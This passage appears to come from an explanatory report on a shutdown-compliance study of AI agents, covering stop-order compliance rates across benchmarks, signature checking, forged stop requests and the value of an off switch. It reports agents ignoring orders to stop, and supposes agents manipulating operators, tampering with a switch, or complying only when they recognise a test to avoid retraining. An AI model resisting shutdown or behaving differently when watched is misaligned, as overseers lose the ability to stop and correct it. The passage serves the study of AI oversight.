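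A signature gives the model much better information, because an outsider can copy the words of an order but cannot produce a valid signature. A model that stopped for every valid signature and ignored all other orders would have no missed orders and no false stops. This works only if the model checks the signature. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped for 99.7 per cent of the signed requests on Terminal-Bench 2 but confirmed the signature of only 7 per cent of them. If it is equally ready to stop for unsigned requests, the signature gives it no protection against forgeries. Biyani and colleagues showed that verification usually reduces missed orders, but they did not measure how far it reduces false stops, because they planted no requests in the runs where models could check signatures.

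False stops matter more when outsiders can write what the agent reads. If a purchasing agent reads only its own company's records, the company may prefer a model that stops too easily. If the agent reads invoices from hundreds of suppliers, any supplier could halt it, and suppliers would be more likely to try once they knew this worked.

A company can avoid the problem with a switch that, like OpenAI's, does not rely on the agent's judgement. The agent could not then prevent a shutdown by refusing, but it could still interfere with the switch beforehand. *ShutdownMod* does not test for such interference. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would count as fully compliant.

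### Using the rates to value the option

In the earlier example with an 80 per cent stopping rate, running the system was worth 5.55 if every order took effect. The value falls to 5.2 if the agent complies with 96.8 per cent of orders, the average on SWE-bench Verified, and to 4.5 if it complies with 90.3 per cent, the average on Terminal-Bench 2. At 52.5 per cent, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 with unsigned requests, the value is only 0.3. By this calculation, most current models comply often enough for the off switch to be worth having, and a company could gain more by noticing trouble sooner than by making an already compliant model slightly more compliant.

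Biyani and colleagues recorded the reply to only one order to stop, so their results may understate what holders could achieve by repeating it. If failures were independent, a second order would cut the failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 9.7 to 0.9 per cent. Repetition would help much less if the model had a lasting reason to continue, such as a belief that the order was fake. Even at GPT-5.6-Sol's failure rate of 0.3 per cent, however, a company that ordered 1,000 agents to stop would expect three of them not to.

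The calculation also assumes that an agent is as likely to stop when it is doing harm as when it is not, which none of these tests can establish. The agents in *ShutdownMod* were doing ordinary software work, and continuing would have done little harm. Their only reason to continue was to finish their assigned task. An agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training might have a stronger reason to continue, and it might also comply in tests to avoid being retrained.

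That last possibility depends partly on whether a model can recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was 95 per cent for tests based on SWE-bench Verified, 97.5 per cent for those based on Terminal-Bench 2, and 79 per cent for those based on SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use scored 81 per cent, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests were hard to distinguish from real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary use, although these estimates do not show whether the tested models themselves recognised the tests.

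Even a perfect record on SWE-chat would not show how a model would behave in the worst cases. Four models had no recorded non-compliance in about 3,000 tests each, but those tests came from only 50 sessions, all of them software work, so they are much less informative than 3,000 separate situations. An agent might disobey only in the one run in 100 that could cause a severe loss. If the test set contained no such runs, the agent would appear perfectly obedient and the holders would overvalue the switch, as they would if they relied on an average stopping rate.

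Bad test results are more useful than good ones to whoever can shut a model down. If a model ignores a quarter of the orders to stop routine work, a company has good reason not to rely on its cooperation in an emergency, but if it obeys every order, the company still needs evidence from riskier conditions. Biyani and colleagues suggest repeating the test on models that researchers have given harmful goals, and putting the shutdown mechanism where the model could tamper with it.
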